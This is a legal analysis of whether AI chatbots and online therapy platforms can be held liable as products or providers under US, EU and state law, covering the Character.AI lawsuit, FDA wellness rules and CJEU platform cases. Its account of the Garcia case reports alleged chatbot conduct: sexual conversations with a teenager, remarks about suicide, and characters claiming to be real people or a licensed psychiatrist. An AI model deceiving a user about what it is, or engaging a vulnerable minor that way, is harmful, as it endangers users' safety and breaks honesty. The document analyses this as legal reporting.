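Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI is the best test so far of whether a chatbot can be a product. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised her allegations about her son, Sewell Setzer. He started using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones* and wrote in his journal about falling in love with one of them. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app attributed his problems to social media. He died in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the character.

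Character Technologies argued that product liability did not apply because its app was a service. It could cite several courts that had refused to treat ideas as products. One rejected a mother's claim that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and another refused to apply strict liability to Dungeons & Dragons books.

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 case about a mushroom encyclopaedia, is closer to medical advice. Two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting the book, and both needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court that covers California held that a book's information is not a product. But it accepted that aeronautical charts can be products, because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be one. A chatbot that answers medical questions has something in common with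 both the encyclopaedia and the chart.

Judge Anne Conway found a more useful comparison in a Florida case against Lyft, the taxi app. A Lyft driver had hit someone, who claimed that the app had distracted the driver. That court treated the app as a product because the claim was about a fault in the app, not any idea it expressed.

Conway divided Garcia's allegations in the same way. Some concerned content, such as sexual conversations and characters' remarks about suicide. Others concerned design: that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters programmed with human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project described this as a ruling that the language model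 is a product, which is broader than what Conway wrote.

Her distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check and much harder to apply to the mannerisms. The app displayed an ellipsis while a character was supposedly typing, which is plainly a design feature. But the characters also wrote "Uhm" and "Heh", which are words in a reply. Conway added that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". A claimant could argue the same about almost anything a chatbot writes, and if courts always accepted that argument, the exception for ideas would disappear. Under a more workable version, the claimant would have to identify a feature that the company could have changed without banning a subject of conversation.

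The distinction could matter to Scott Winters, the former pastor suing OpenAI over advice about his health. If he argues only that ChatGPT gave him wrong information, OpenAI can cite the mushroom case. His product claim would be stronger if he could show that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to reassure people, or left out a check that would send someone with symptoms of an embolism to hospital. Showing either would require evidence about training and testing that OpenAI has and patients lack.

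Product liability applies to much less of what telehealth companies do, because a therapist's advice is a service whichever app delivers it. A patient could still have a claim if a software fault kept an urgent message from reaching the therapist.

### The claims that survived

Conway dismissed only one of the claims against Character Technologies.

| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Survived, for faults in the app | The harmful conversations allegedly depended on design choices |
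| Negligence | Survived | The company created a foreseeable risk that it was able to control |
| Failure to warn | Survived | Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers |
| Deceptive and unfair practices | Survived | Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people |
| Breach of a Florida law on sexual conduct towards children online | Survived | Neither side had properly argued whether the chats counted as simulated sexual activity |
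| Unjust enrichment | Survived | It was too early to say whether access to the app was a fair return for Sewell's fees and data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The alleged conduct was not outrageous enough in law, and was not directed at Garcia |

The negligence ruling is most relevant to companies that deny a professional role. Character.AI argued that it had no special relationship with Sewell, and Conway agreed that Garcia had cited no authority for comparing the company to a hospital with a patient in its custody. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, so Garcia did not have to argue that the company had acted as her son's therapist.

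The deception claim survived because Sewell allegedly believed that the characters were real people. He had talked to one described as a licensed therapist, but Conway noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that he believed the licence was real.

Google said it was an investor and a supplier of services and had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway kept Google in the case. Garcia had alleged that Google contributed technology to the underlying model and supplied computing power without which the app "wouldn't be a product". If so, Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component. Garcia had also alleged that Google's own researchers had identified the dangers, which supported a claim that Google had knowingly helped Character.AI.

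Under this reasoning, a company that rents its model to a companion site might share the liability. But Google had unusually close ties to Character.AI, whose founders had worked on the technology at Google and later returned there. A model maker that sells the same access to every customer would have a better defence.

### How the case ended

Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had reached a settlement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The companies also settled with families in other states. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) lists cases in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and quotes the filing's "mediated settlement in principle". The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement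 or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the app was defective. At trial, Garcia would have had to prove that a particular design choice caused her son's death, and the company could have offered evidence of other causes. Experts for both sides might also have argued over whether a safer design was practical. No appeals court reviewed Conway's distinction between design and ideas, and other judges don't have to follow it.

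Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling matters. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats it as part of a trend in which courts applied design-based reasoning first to social media and now to a chatbot. A post on Eric Goldman's blog warned that interim wins like this one might offer claimants "false hope". Both could be right. Garcia defeated the argument that software can never be a product, which would have ended many cases at the start, but proving a defect is a separate and more expensive task. The coordinated lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT may let a California court hear evidence of a defect.

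### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive extends the definition of "product" to software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Claimants under the new rules will not have to argue about whether software is a product. Each member state has to write the rules into its own law.

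Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given how they will foreseeably use it. Injury includes medically recognised harm to a person's psychological health, which makes the directive well suited to claims about AI companions. If the technology is so complex that a claimant would have excessive difficulty proving a defect, a court can in some circumstances presume one.

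The directive makes a distinction like Conway's, because its preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. A company could argue that a chatbot's bad medical answer is only information. This argument looks weaker for a chatbot than for a book, since the preamble also counts AI systems as software, and this software is made to produce answers.

The directive also covers businesses other than the manufacturer. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* lists importers, agents and companies that store and ship goods. An online marketplace can be liable too, but only if it presented the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was supplying it, and if it failed to name a responsible business within a month of the injured person's request. A marketplace that makes clear who the seller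 is can therefore still be a true intermediary.

A company that builds its own companion app is the manufacturer, even if users write the characters' descriptions, so the marketplace rules do not protect it.

Companies cannot use a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person under the directive. A cap like BetterHelp's, which limits claims to a year's payments, would not reduce the damages for an injury that defective software caused. It might still apply to a claim over a therapist's bad advice, because the directive does not cover that kind of service.

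The 1985 law still governs products that were already on the market. This may lead to disputes about chatbots, because a company can replace the model behind an app without changing the app's name. A claimant will want to call the new model a new product, and the company might call it an update.

### How regulators infer a medical purpose

US law defines a medical device partly by its purpose, including products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions" or in treating or preventing disease. The maker of a device may need the FDA's permission before selling it, and may have to follow quality rules and report injuries. The FDA can act even if no patient has been injured and no advertisement was false.

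Cooley explains that FDA regulations allow the agency to look beyond a company's label and infer a product's intended use from its design, its advertising, the company's statements and the circumstances in which people get it. In a 1992 case about surgeons' gloves, a federal court in Puerto Rico wrote that a manufacturer could not escape by "merely" saying that it did not intend to sell a device. If a company sold strips that changed colour with a person's blood sugar, the FDA could still infer a medical use even if the box said "novelty item".

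The FDA applied this reasoning to Whoop, which makes a fitness band. In July 2025 it warned the company that a feature estimating blood pressure was an unauthorised device, although Whoop called it a wellness feature. The agency considered measuring blood pressure inherently connected with diagnosing high blood pressure. Six months later, it relaxed its position and published guidance that allowed some wellness bands to report blood pressure.

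### The general-wellness exception

In 2016, Congress excluded software from the definition of a medical device if it is intended for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) contrasts this exclusion with the treatment of other wellness products, which rely on the FDA's decision not to enforce its rules. The FDA can reverse that decision, but it can't repeal the software exclusion because Congress enacted it.

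The FDA's guidance *General Wellness* (2026), published on 6 January, explains how the agency reads the exception. A product may claim to promote relaxation, manage stress, improve sleep or boost self-esteem, but not to treat an anxiety disorder or an eating disorder. The guidance also permits some references to illness if it is well accepted that a healthy lifestyle helps. For example, an app may record someone's sleep, work and exercise and claim that this "may help living well with anxiety".

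Other parts of the guidance are stricter. In a passage about products that estimate bodily measurements, the FDA wrote that a product falls outside the exception if its advertising, user interface or functionality refers to specific diseases or gives treatment guidance. A wellness product may tell users that seeing a professional could help, but that notice may not name a disease or call the result abnormal.

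None of the guidance's nine worked examples is a chatbot, so applying these rules to one takes some guesswork. A chatbot's replies are presumably part of its functionality. If so, a company could advertise cautiously and still lose the exception because of the chatbot's replies. A chatbot that detects signs of a serious illness might be safer for the user if it named the illness, but the limit on notices would give its maker a legal reason to keep the message vague.

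### A chatbot that gives stress tips

A chatbot that suggests breathing exercises and a regular bedtime should fit the exception if its maker advertises it for relaxation. But users can raise any subject. Someone who opens the app to complain about work may later mention that they have stopped eating.

This problem came up in November 2025, when an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), psychologist Thomas Hull said that Slingshot AI's app Ash helps people with stress and relationship problems, and that wellness products like it can stay low-risk under the existing rules. He later added that the company repeatedly tells users the app cannot diagnose. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, replied in effect that the distinction was flawed, because vulnerable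 users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. She also doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed a warning.

Hull's position fits the law better, since the exception depends on what a product is for, but Zuckerman better describes how people use these apps. A regulator could reconcile the two by looking at what the chatbot does once a conversation becomes serious. The maker's claim that the app is for wellness is more credible if the chatbot stops coaching and directs the user to a person who can help, and hard to defend if it starts working through a treatment for depression.

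### A chatbot that names a disorder

A chatbot might ask how long a user has felt low, whether they are sleeping and whether they have lost interest in things, then tell them they have major depression. Diagnosis ordinarily means finding out whether someone has a disease. A "this is not a diagnosis" disclaimer under the reply would therefore contradict the product's design, and the FDA could give it little weight.

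Doctronic's "AI doctor" is a real product that comes close to this. It discusses symptoms, suggests diagnoses and sometimes refers users to a human physician, according to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*.

Even so, the FDA might not enforce its device rules against such a chatbot. Under a separate software policy, it does not intend to enforce them against programs that match a checklist of common symptoms to a list of possible conditions and advise users when to see a doctor. Older symptom checkers fit that description well. A chatbot that names a single disorder and recommends a treatment goes beyond it, but one that offers several possibilities and suggests an appointment might not.

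Emilie, the Character.AI character that claimed to be a psychiatrist, is a harder case. Offering to assess a patient for depression sounds like a medical purpose, but the company built one system to play every kind of character and can argue that it intended none of them for medicine. The FDA would have to rely on narrower evidence, such as how the site listed and promoted its psychiatrist characters.

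### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their health records and ask for help understanding test results, preparing for appointments and planning a healthier routine. In its announcement, OpenAI stated that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard.

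The Petrie-Flom Center essay argues that ChatGPT Health is a medical device anyway. OpenAI knows that people ask its chatbots medical questions, and many will use ChatGPT Health to avoid the cost of seeing a doctor about a cough or a mark on their skin. The essay treats any lack of restrictions on such use as part of the product's design, and therefore as evidence of intended use.

That argument relies too heavily on what users are likely to do. People also type their symptoms into search engines, and few would call a search engine a medical device. FDA regulations give this objection some support. Under a provision added in 2021, a maker's knowledge that doctors use a lawfully marketed device for another purpose does not by itself create a new intended use. The provision does not directly cover ChatGPT Health, but it suggests that a regulator should need more than knowledge of users' habits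 to establish a medical intended use.

The uploaded records are better evidence of intended medical use. A search engine returns the same page about cholesterol to everyone, while ChatGPT Health can explain what one user's cholesterol result means given their other results. This is hard to describe as encouraging a healthy lifestyle. OpenAI also can't rely on Congress's separate exclusion for software that supports clinical decisions, because it covers tools for health professionals, not patients.

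A single product can combine functions that differ in legal status. Listing questions to ask at an appointment is probably not a medical device function, while interpreting an abnormal blood test could well be one. OpenAI's disclaimer would carry more weight if the chatbot declined to interpret such results, or if testing showed that it consistently avoided naming a likely illness.

### Authority that the FDA rarely uses

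This may matter little if the FDA doesn't act. Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* reported that the agency did not regulate most AI mental health tools on the market. The November 2025 committee did not change that. It discussed products intended to diagnose or treat a psychiatric condition, which exclude most of the chatbots people talk to, and its chair said at the start that it would not focus on widely available generative AI tools. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

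The committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members thought it could bring therapy to more people, particularly in rural areas. They were more comfortable with using it for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression, and wanted its label to state clearly that it was not a human therapist. RAPS's *FDA questions on GenAI-enabled chatbots* reported that the committee was also wary of letting people at higher risk use it without a clinician's oversight.

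Cooley thinks the FDA already has enough authority, and attributes the lack of enforcement to timing and limited resources. Those are probably only part of the explanation. In January 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that companies did not need FDA regulation if their software was "simply providing information", according to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. This sounds like a policy choice. A chatbot company could quote Makary's statement, although his interview doesn't change the statute.

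Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) defends the policy, arguing that strict oversight would impose heavy costs on new companies and that tools which help people prevent illness could save money and improve health. This is persuasive for a sleep tracker but less so for a chatbot that tells someone which illness they have. Makary himself said he didn't want people changing their medicines because of a screening tool.

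The FDA may yet write rules for these products. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments by 19 October (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reported that the agency is considering a competence test loosely based on how clinicians earn their credentials. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reported that some lawyers question whether the agency has authority over devices that can do the work of doctors, whom the states have always licensed.

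Groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety of generative AI medical devices, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. They also have an interest in making developers responsible, since doctors and hospitals might otherwise be liable.

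The paper does not determine whether ChatGPT is a device. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that the paper covers only products that already meet the legal definition of a device, and that it is neither draft nor final guidance. A company that denies its product has a medical purpose can therefore treat the paper as not covering that product.

Some companies accept that their software is a medical device. In June 2026 UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared its software, which the company called the first medical device to use language models that talk to patients (McGuireWoods, *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, 2026). Clinicians deploy the software, which connects to their patients' records. Less candid competitors can avoid FDA review by calling a similar chatbot a wellness product, which gives them an advantage over UpDoc.

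FDA authorisation could also make it harder for injured people to sue. Michael Abrams, of the consumer group Public Citizen, warned the advisory committee that companies might use it to shield themselves from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that approval through the FDA's most demanding process blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety. Devices cleared through the easier route, as UpDoc's was, generally don't get that protection. But if the FDA approved a therapy chatbot through the most demanding process, the company could have a defence against claims like Garcia's that was unavailable to Character.AI.

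## When control over a service makes the platform its provider

A claimant can win a product liability case without proving that the company is more than an intermediary. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has directly addressed platforms' claims to be only intermediaries in cases about taxis, holiday lets and medicines sold online. It examines how much of the underlying service the platform controls.

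### The Uber judgment

In 2014 Elite Taxi, an association of taxi drivers in Barcelona, sued Uber for unfair competition. Uber's drivers were amateurs who used their own cars, and neither they nor the company had the taxi licences the city required. Uber described itself as a technological platform that connected drivers with passengers.

That description had a practical purpose because EU law protects companies that offer information society services from another EU country against many local restrictions, but does not give transport companies the same protection. The law defines an information society service as one normally provided for payment, at a distance, by electronic means and at the user's request.

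In the CJEU's *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the judges accepted part of Uber's argument. Connecting a driver with a passenger is, in principle, a separate service from driving the passenger somewhere. But they held that Uber did more than connect people, for these reasons:

- Uber selected the drivers.
- Without the app, the drivers would not have offered rides and passengers would not have used them.
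- Uber had "decisive influence" over the conditions of the ride. It set at least the maximum fare, took the passenger's money before paying the driver a share, and had some control over the cars and the drivers' conduct, which could lead to a driver's exclusion.

The Court concluded that Uber's app was an integral part of a service whose main component was transport. Each EU country could therefore regulate Uber under its own transport rules.

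The Court classified Uber's service as transport even though Uber did not drive any of the cars. This makes the judgment a problem for a therapy company whose defence is that therapists conduct the sessions. But the Court decided only how to classify Uber's service under the EU's rules on access to national markets, not whether Uber employed the drivers or was liable if one of them injured a passenger. It also did not explain how much weight each factor has, so a company that meets only some of them can still argue that it is not the provider.

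### Airbnb and Star Taxi App

Two later platforms persuaded the Court that they were intermediaries. A French tourism association had complained that Airbnb was acting as an estate agent without a licence. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *France cannot require Airbnb to hold an estate agent’s professional licence* (2019), gives the main reasons the Court found Airbnb's service separate from the accommodation. Airbnb mainly provided a tool for listing and finding places to stay. Hosts and guests had plenty of other ways to find each other, some long established. Nothing in the case file indicated that Airbnb set or capped the rent.

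Airbnb also offered insurance, photography, a payment service and a tool for estimating rent. Taylor Wessing's *Traveltech and the country or origin principle*, a law firm's commentary, also lists a system for rating users. The Court treated all of these as extras. Both Uber and Airbnb handled the customer's money, so doing that is not enough to make a platform the provider.

Star Taxi App, in Bucharest, had even less control over the service. Passengers chose from its list of available taxi drivers and paid the driver directly. The city fined the company about €929 for operating without authorisation. According to the CJEU's *A service that puts taxi passengers directly in touch with taxi drivers* (2020), the app was an add-on to an existing taxi trade.

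| Factor | Uber | Airbnb | Star Taxi App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Uber set at least the maximum fare | Airbnb did not set or cap rents | The app did not set fares |
| Choice of provider | Uber selected the drivers | Airbnb did not select the hosts | Passengers chose from a list |
| Payment | Uber collected it and paid the driver a share | Airbnb offered a payment service | Passengers paid the driver |
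| Quality and conduct | Uber had some control and could exclude drivers | Airbnb had a rating system but no decisive influence | The app had no control |
| Would people offer the service without the platform? | No, in the Court's view | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Part of a transport service | Intermediary | Intermediary |

Being an intermediary did not give either company general immunity from licensing rules. Airbnb could resist the French licensing law because France had broken EU rules by not notifying the European Commission of it. The Court held that Bucharest could extend its authorisation scheme for telephone dispatchers to Star Taxi App if the scheme met certain conditions.

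### Who sells the medicine?

Doctipharma, a French company, ran a website where people could buy non-prescription medicines from pharmacies that subscribed to it. An association of pharmacy groups argued that Doctipharma was taking part in the sale of medicines although it was not a pharmacist. A commercial court in Nanterre ordered the company to stop, an appeal court in Versailles accepted that the site was only a technical platform, and France's highest civil court set that decision aside.

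In *Doctipharma* (2024), the CJEU told the French judges to determine, as a question of fact, whether Doctipharma or the pharmacists carried out the sale. France could prohibit the service if Doctipharma was the seller, but if the company only connected buyers with pharmacists, France could not prohibit it on the ground that Doctipharma was selling medicines without being a pharmacist. The Court did not need the Uber factors, which test whether an online service is part of something that EU law classifies differently, such as transport. Selling medicine through a website is also an online service, so Doctipharma's classification would be the same whether it sold the medicines or only connected buyers with pharmacists.

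This question suits health platforms better than the one in Uber because a court can apply it to a prescription or a therapy session as easily as to a box of painkillers. The CJEU left the answer to the French judges and gave them no list of factors to consider. Evidence about price, selection and payment would still be an obvious place to start.

### Applying the factors to an online therapy company

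The CJEU has not ruled on an online therapy company, so applying its factors to one is a prediction. BetterHelp's terms are detailed enough to attempt one.

BetterHelp sets its subscription price and can change it after giving notice. Users pay weekly, every four weeks or quarterly. According to BetterHelp, it charges users as soon as they complete the payment, which may be some time before they have a therapist. It may also charge $15 for a session that the user misses or cancels late. This looks like more control over price than Uber had, since the Court mentioned only a maximum fare.

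BetterHelp also selects the therapist, whereas Star Taxi App's passengers chose their own drivers. Its formula matches each user with a therapist who has opted in to serving that location, although the user can switch to another. The first main factor the company lists is data that it "considers indicative of sustained therapist/client engagement". Continuity can help a client, but it also keeps the subscription going, so BetterHelp's influence over the match goes well beyond checking licences.

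BetterHelp's terms describe therapists as "fully independent" when they provide therapy, and that is probably accurate for what a therapist says in a session. Uber also left the driving to its drivers, so that independence alone would not protect BetterHelp. But therapy requires far more professional judgement than driving a taxi, so a court might give the therapist's independence more weight.

The last factor helps BetterHelp most. Therapists treated people long before the company existed, and clients can find one through a doctor, a directory or a friend. In this respect therapists resemble Bucharest's taxi drivers more than Uber's non-professional drivers. Hims & Hers would find it harder to rely on this factor, because the medical groups that treat its US patients have no other business.

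A court could reasonably decide either way about whether BetterHelp is the provider of the therapy. Its control over price and selection suggests that it is, but therapists belong to an independent profession, which suggests that it is not. The company's Australian terms might count against it. They say that the company does not itself provide therapy but "gives Members a right to receive the Therapist Services", and selling that right is close to selling therapy.

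### Applying them to an AI companion

No CJEU judgment applies these factors to an AI companion either, but most of them point to the company as the provider. It sets the subscription price, collects the money, and chooses the model and the safety filters. Its system generates every reply, which gives the company more control over the conversation than Uber had over a driver or BetterHelp has over a therapist. Nobody else could continue the conversation if the site closed.

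The company could most plausibly claim that the separate provider is the user who wrote the character. That user created a listing, as an Airbnb host does, but the host also supplies a room. Someone who writes a character called "Dr Lane" supplies only a description and may never learn that anyone has used it.

It is therefore easy to show that a companion company provides the conversation, but the company can accept this and still deny that the conversation is therapy or medicine. A licensing board would have to prove separately that it is, as Pennsylvania is trying to do with the character Emilie. The Uber case did not raise this problem because nobody doubted that a car journey was transport. Once the Court had tied Uber to the journey, it followed that Uber provided a transport service. The factors are most useful against a company that tries to blame the character's author.

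### Who provides which part of a dental treatment

In September 2025 the CJEU decided a case about DrSmile, a brand of clear dental aligners. The Spanish text of the judgment, *Asunto C-115/24* (2025), describes how two related German companies and a local dentist divided the work.

1. Urban Technology advertised DrSmile on its website, where an Austrian customer could book an appointment with a partner dentist nearby. The company's registered business was services in the field of "lifestyle products".
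2. The dentist took the patient's history, explained the treatment and scanned the jaw. She also did any dental work that the patient needed first, and sent the images and a recommendation to Germany.
3. DZK Deutsche Zahnklinik, a licensed German dental clinic whose owners were not dentists, contracted with the patient for the whole treatment and paid the partner dentist.
4. The clinic got the aligners from Urban Technology, which ordered them from other firms.
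5. Patients sent photographs of their teeth through the clinic's app, and the clinic monitored their progress.

Austria's dental chamber sued one of the partner dentists, whom the Court calls UJ, arguing that she was helping foreign companies practise dentistry in Austria without the required authorisation. The first court refused an injunction. An appeal court largely granted one, holding that the clinic was providing dentistry in Austria with UJ as its agent. Austria's supreme court was inclined to agree, since the patient's only contract was with the clinic. It asked the CJEU whether the whole treatment counted as telemedicine.

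The CJEU held that it did not. Telemedicine covers only care that a provider gives without being in the same place as the patient. UJ's examinations were therefore ordinary Austrian dentistry, and the clinic's remote care was telemedicine, which must comply with the law of the country where the provider is established. It made no difference which part was larger.

The Austrian judges had asked whether the Uber and Airbnb decisions required them to treat the care from UJ and the clinic as one service. The CJEU replied that those decisions concern online platforms necessarily linked to another service. Each healthcare service, by contrast, requires its own professional skills. UJ and the clinic each provided care "autonomously", even though they treated the same teeth under the same brand.

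The result is mixed for companies that call themselves intermediaries. The clinic was a provider, with a provider's duties under German law, even though its patients were in Austria and it had hired a local dentist to examine them. But it was not the provider of the examination, even though it paid the dentist and had the only contract with the patient. The Court assigned none of the care to Urban Technology, which owned the website that attracted the patient.

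Dividing the treatment this way gives lawyers a clear answer but could be hard on patients. Someone whose aligners damaged their teeth might have to find out whether the scan or the treatment plan caused the damage before knowing which country's professional rules applied. A dentist would say that the plan depends on the scan, so it may be impossible to separate the two.

The judgment also makes the Uber factors less important for therapy delivered entirely by video or message. The Court accepted that remote care can itself be an information society service. If so, there is no transport-like service that the platform could be treated as part of, and a court returns to the *Doctipharma* question of who in fact provides the care.

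### The Austrian cases since then

Austrian courts have begun to apply the judgment. On 26 March 2026 the supreme court considered the case of another partner dentist, and in OGH (2026) it wrote that the decisive question was whether he had good grounds for believing that the German companies were acting lawfully. A parallel decision, also OGH (2026), set the same standard. This standard is generous to the dentist, who needs only a legal position he can reasonably defend, even if it is wrong.

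In another Austrian case, reproduced on the legal database Jusline, a court did hold that a company was practising through its partners. The company had advertised dental services alongside medical products it sold. It said that it did no dental work in Austria and that its partner dentists were only its agents in dealing with customers. The first court granted an interim injunction, reasoning that if the dentists were carrying out the company's obligations, the company was providing dentistry through them, and Austrian law reserves dentistry for dentists. An appeal court upheld the injunction. The order was not a judgment on the merits, but it shows why BetterHelp is careful to say that its therapists are not its agents.

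### One service under several descriptions

BetterHelp's global terms call the people on its platform therapists and their work therapy, but separate clauses describe the service differently for users in particular countries.

| Country | How BetterHelp describes the service there |
|---|---|
| Austria | Support from psychologists qualified in Germany, who may not diagnose or treat medical conditions or provide psychotherapy |
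| Switzerland | Support from counsellors qualified in Germany, who are not psychologists under Swiss law and may not provide psychotherapy |
| Germany | Services outside insurance and regulated tariffs, within the limits of the therapist's credentials |
| France | Therapy from people who are not medical professionals; no telemedicine or telehealth "as regulated under French law" |
| Spain | Services for the "prevention and treatment of mental health disorders" |

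In France, BetterHelp even changes the vocabulary. Wherever the contract says "telehealth", French users must read "virtual health".

Each country decides who may use the title of psychologist or psychotherapist and what its insurers will pay for, so a single description of BetterHelp's service would be wrong in some places. This explains the varying clauses better than a wish to avoid local regulators does. The clauses are also useful to Austrians, who can learn before paying that the person on the screen can't treat a disorder.

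The clauses are harder to defend as a way of informing users. A user in Vienna who signs up for online therapy has to read well into the contract to learn that they will not get psychotherapy. Under the FTC's overall-impression test, a clause that far into the contract would do little to correct a misleading advertisement. European consumer law has its own rules on misleading advertising, and BetterHelp accepts in its terms that the choice of Delaware law does not remove mandatory consumer rights in the user's own country.

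The clauses are also evidence about how much BetterHelp controls the service. BetterHelp can state in advance that Austrian users will get German-qualified psychologists because it has decided what kind of professional they will see before matching anyone. It sets the price and runs the matching in Austria as it does in Spain. A court that looked only at the contract could miss that little besides the service's legal name differs between the two countries.

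### Deciding how data is used

European data-protection law identifies the responsible company in a similar way. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the controller, which is whoever determines the purposes and means of using personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. If a company starts to decide why and how to use the data, the regulation treats it as a controller, even if its contract calls it a processor.

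Different companies can be controllers of different steps, which resembles the division in the DrSmile case. In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The CJEU held that the shop was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards.

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, applied these rules to the companion app Replika. In February 2023 it ordered Replika's maker, the US company Luka, to stop using Italian users' data. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had not identified a proper legal basis for using the data, had given users an inadequate privacy notice, and had no system for checking users' ages, although it said minors could not use the app. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind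 Replika.

Luka was the controller because it had decided what data to collect from users and what to do with it. The Garante therefore did not have to decide whether Replika was a therapist, a friend or a game. The Garante is a regulator, and Luka was entitled to challenge its decision in court, so the decision does not show how a judge would apply the law. But Luka would find it hard to argue that someone else had made those choices about the data.

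The CJEU has since applied the controller concept to a company that actually hosted other people's words. In *Russmedia* (2025), an anonymous user of a Romanian classified-advertising site posted an advertisement falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services. The Court held that the site's operator was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement and could not use the EU's protection for hosts to avoid its data-protection duties. A companion site that lets users build characters based on real people could face the same argument.

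Controller status, however, makes a company responsible only for what it does with a user's confession, not for the quality of the reply. A user who received terrible advice from an app with a flawless privacy notice would need other legal grounds to sue.

### Does a control test reward neglect?

The most serious objection to a control test is that it gives platforms a reason to supervise less. Uber's power to exclude bad drivers counted against it, while Star Taxi App benefited from having no control over the quality of its drivers or their cars. By the same logic, a therapy company that reads complaints and removes dangerous therapists looks more like a provider than does a competitor that lists anyone without checking. After the Prodigy ruling, Congress passed Section 230 to remove a very similar incentive.

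The case law gives companies some reassurance, because none of these judgments treated a platform as the provider on the basis of safety checks alone. The CJEU mentioned Uber's quality control alongside its power over fares and its selection of drivers, and Airbnb's rating system did not make it the accommodation provider. But none of the judgments ruled out safety checks as a factor, so a cautious lawyer might still advise a company to do fewer of them.

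Courts could reduce the problem by distinguishing commercial control from supervision. A company is running a therapy business if it sets the price, keeps the customer's payment details and assigns clients partly by how long they are likely to stay. Checking a licence or suspending a therapist after a complaint is what people would want any intermediary to do. The distinction would not always be clear. BetterHelp's quality score, for instance, combines punctuality and user ratings, which protect clients but also help sell subscriptions.

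To remain an intermediary under that approach, a therapy platform could let therapists set their own fees and let users choose from a list, while still checking licences. Users might be no worse off.

The objection is much weaker when applied to AI companions. A companion company that stops monitoring its chatbot has not handed control to anyone else, because it still sets the price and its system still writes every reply. It has even less to gain under the EU's new product liability directive, because a company that builds its own app is the manufacturer however little it supervises the conversations.

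## Laws that remove the defence in advance

To decide whether a platform is the provider, a court must determine who sets the price, picks the professional and controls the replies. A legislature can avoid that inquiry by placing the duty to comply on the developer or operator of an AI system. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey by an app maker, counts eighteen such laws in sixteen US states, all written in under two years.

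Some of these laws are title rules, which forbid a company from letting its AI claim or imply that it has a professional licence. Others are service bans, which forbid a company from offering AI therapy at all. Still others impose conduct duties, such as requiring a notice or a crisis procedure, whatever the company calls its product.

Tennessee restricts only what a company may claim about its AI. Colorado does the same and goes further only for licensed therapists. In either state, an unlicensed company can still run a chatbot that comforts unhappy people if it is careful about how it describes the chatbot. News reports often describe such title rules as bans. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists both states, along with Maine, Rhode Island, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada.

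### Rules about titles and claims

California already made it a crime for unlicensed people to use certain words and letters that imply they are health professionals. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends those rules to anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system with such terms in its "advertising or functionality". Functionality presumably includes a chatbot's replies. If so, a companion chatbot company could not escape liability by showing that a user wrote the character, because the company still deploys the system. Licensing boards enforce the law and can seek injunctions. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, so a popular character could produce thousands of violations.

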